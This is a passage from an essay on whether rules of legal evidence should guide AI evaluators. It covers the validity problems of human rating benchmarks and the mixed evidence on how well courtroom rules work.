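This advantage depends on having good answers to test against. It is large for arithmetic and runnable programs, but much smaller for qualities such as good writing. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers often validate evaluators against human ratings that are themselves inconsistent. In one popular collection of news summaries, people rated fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Later studies compared AI evaluators with these ratings but had the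 evaluators use different scales, such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and sometimes different definitions of fluency. An evaluator can score consistently and still measure the wrong thing, and testing it on thousands of cases won't reveal this if the human ratings have the same fault.

### Do the rules work even in court?

Another objection is that developers shouldn't copy rules that courts have hardly tested. Jury instructions work only partly, and judges keep admitting convictions that have little to do with honesty. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that it is intrinsically difficult to measure whether a legal opinion is correct or an award of damages appropriate. Their review concentrates on predictions of events such as a defendant's failure to appear in court, because these are easier to check. Even then, if a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can see whether the defendant would have missed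 the hearing. They found mixed results in studies comparing judges' predictions with those of algorithms.

The objection is right about the second premise. We don't know that the rules of evidence make verdicts more accurate overall, and their long use in court isn't enough reason to build them into an evaluator.

But the distinctions behind the rules hold even when juries apply them poorly. A statement is different from the fact it asserts, and repeating it adds no new evidence. These points follow from logic and probability, so they apply to AI evaluators too.

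Whether a procedure such as a limiting instruction works, by contrast, depends on who has to follow it. A developer can test the procedure directly on the evaluator, so the lack of validation in court matters less than it seems. The results may be better or worse than in court. Some jurors may resent being told to ignore something, and a model may not, but a strict instruction can also make the model overlook real differences in quality.
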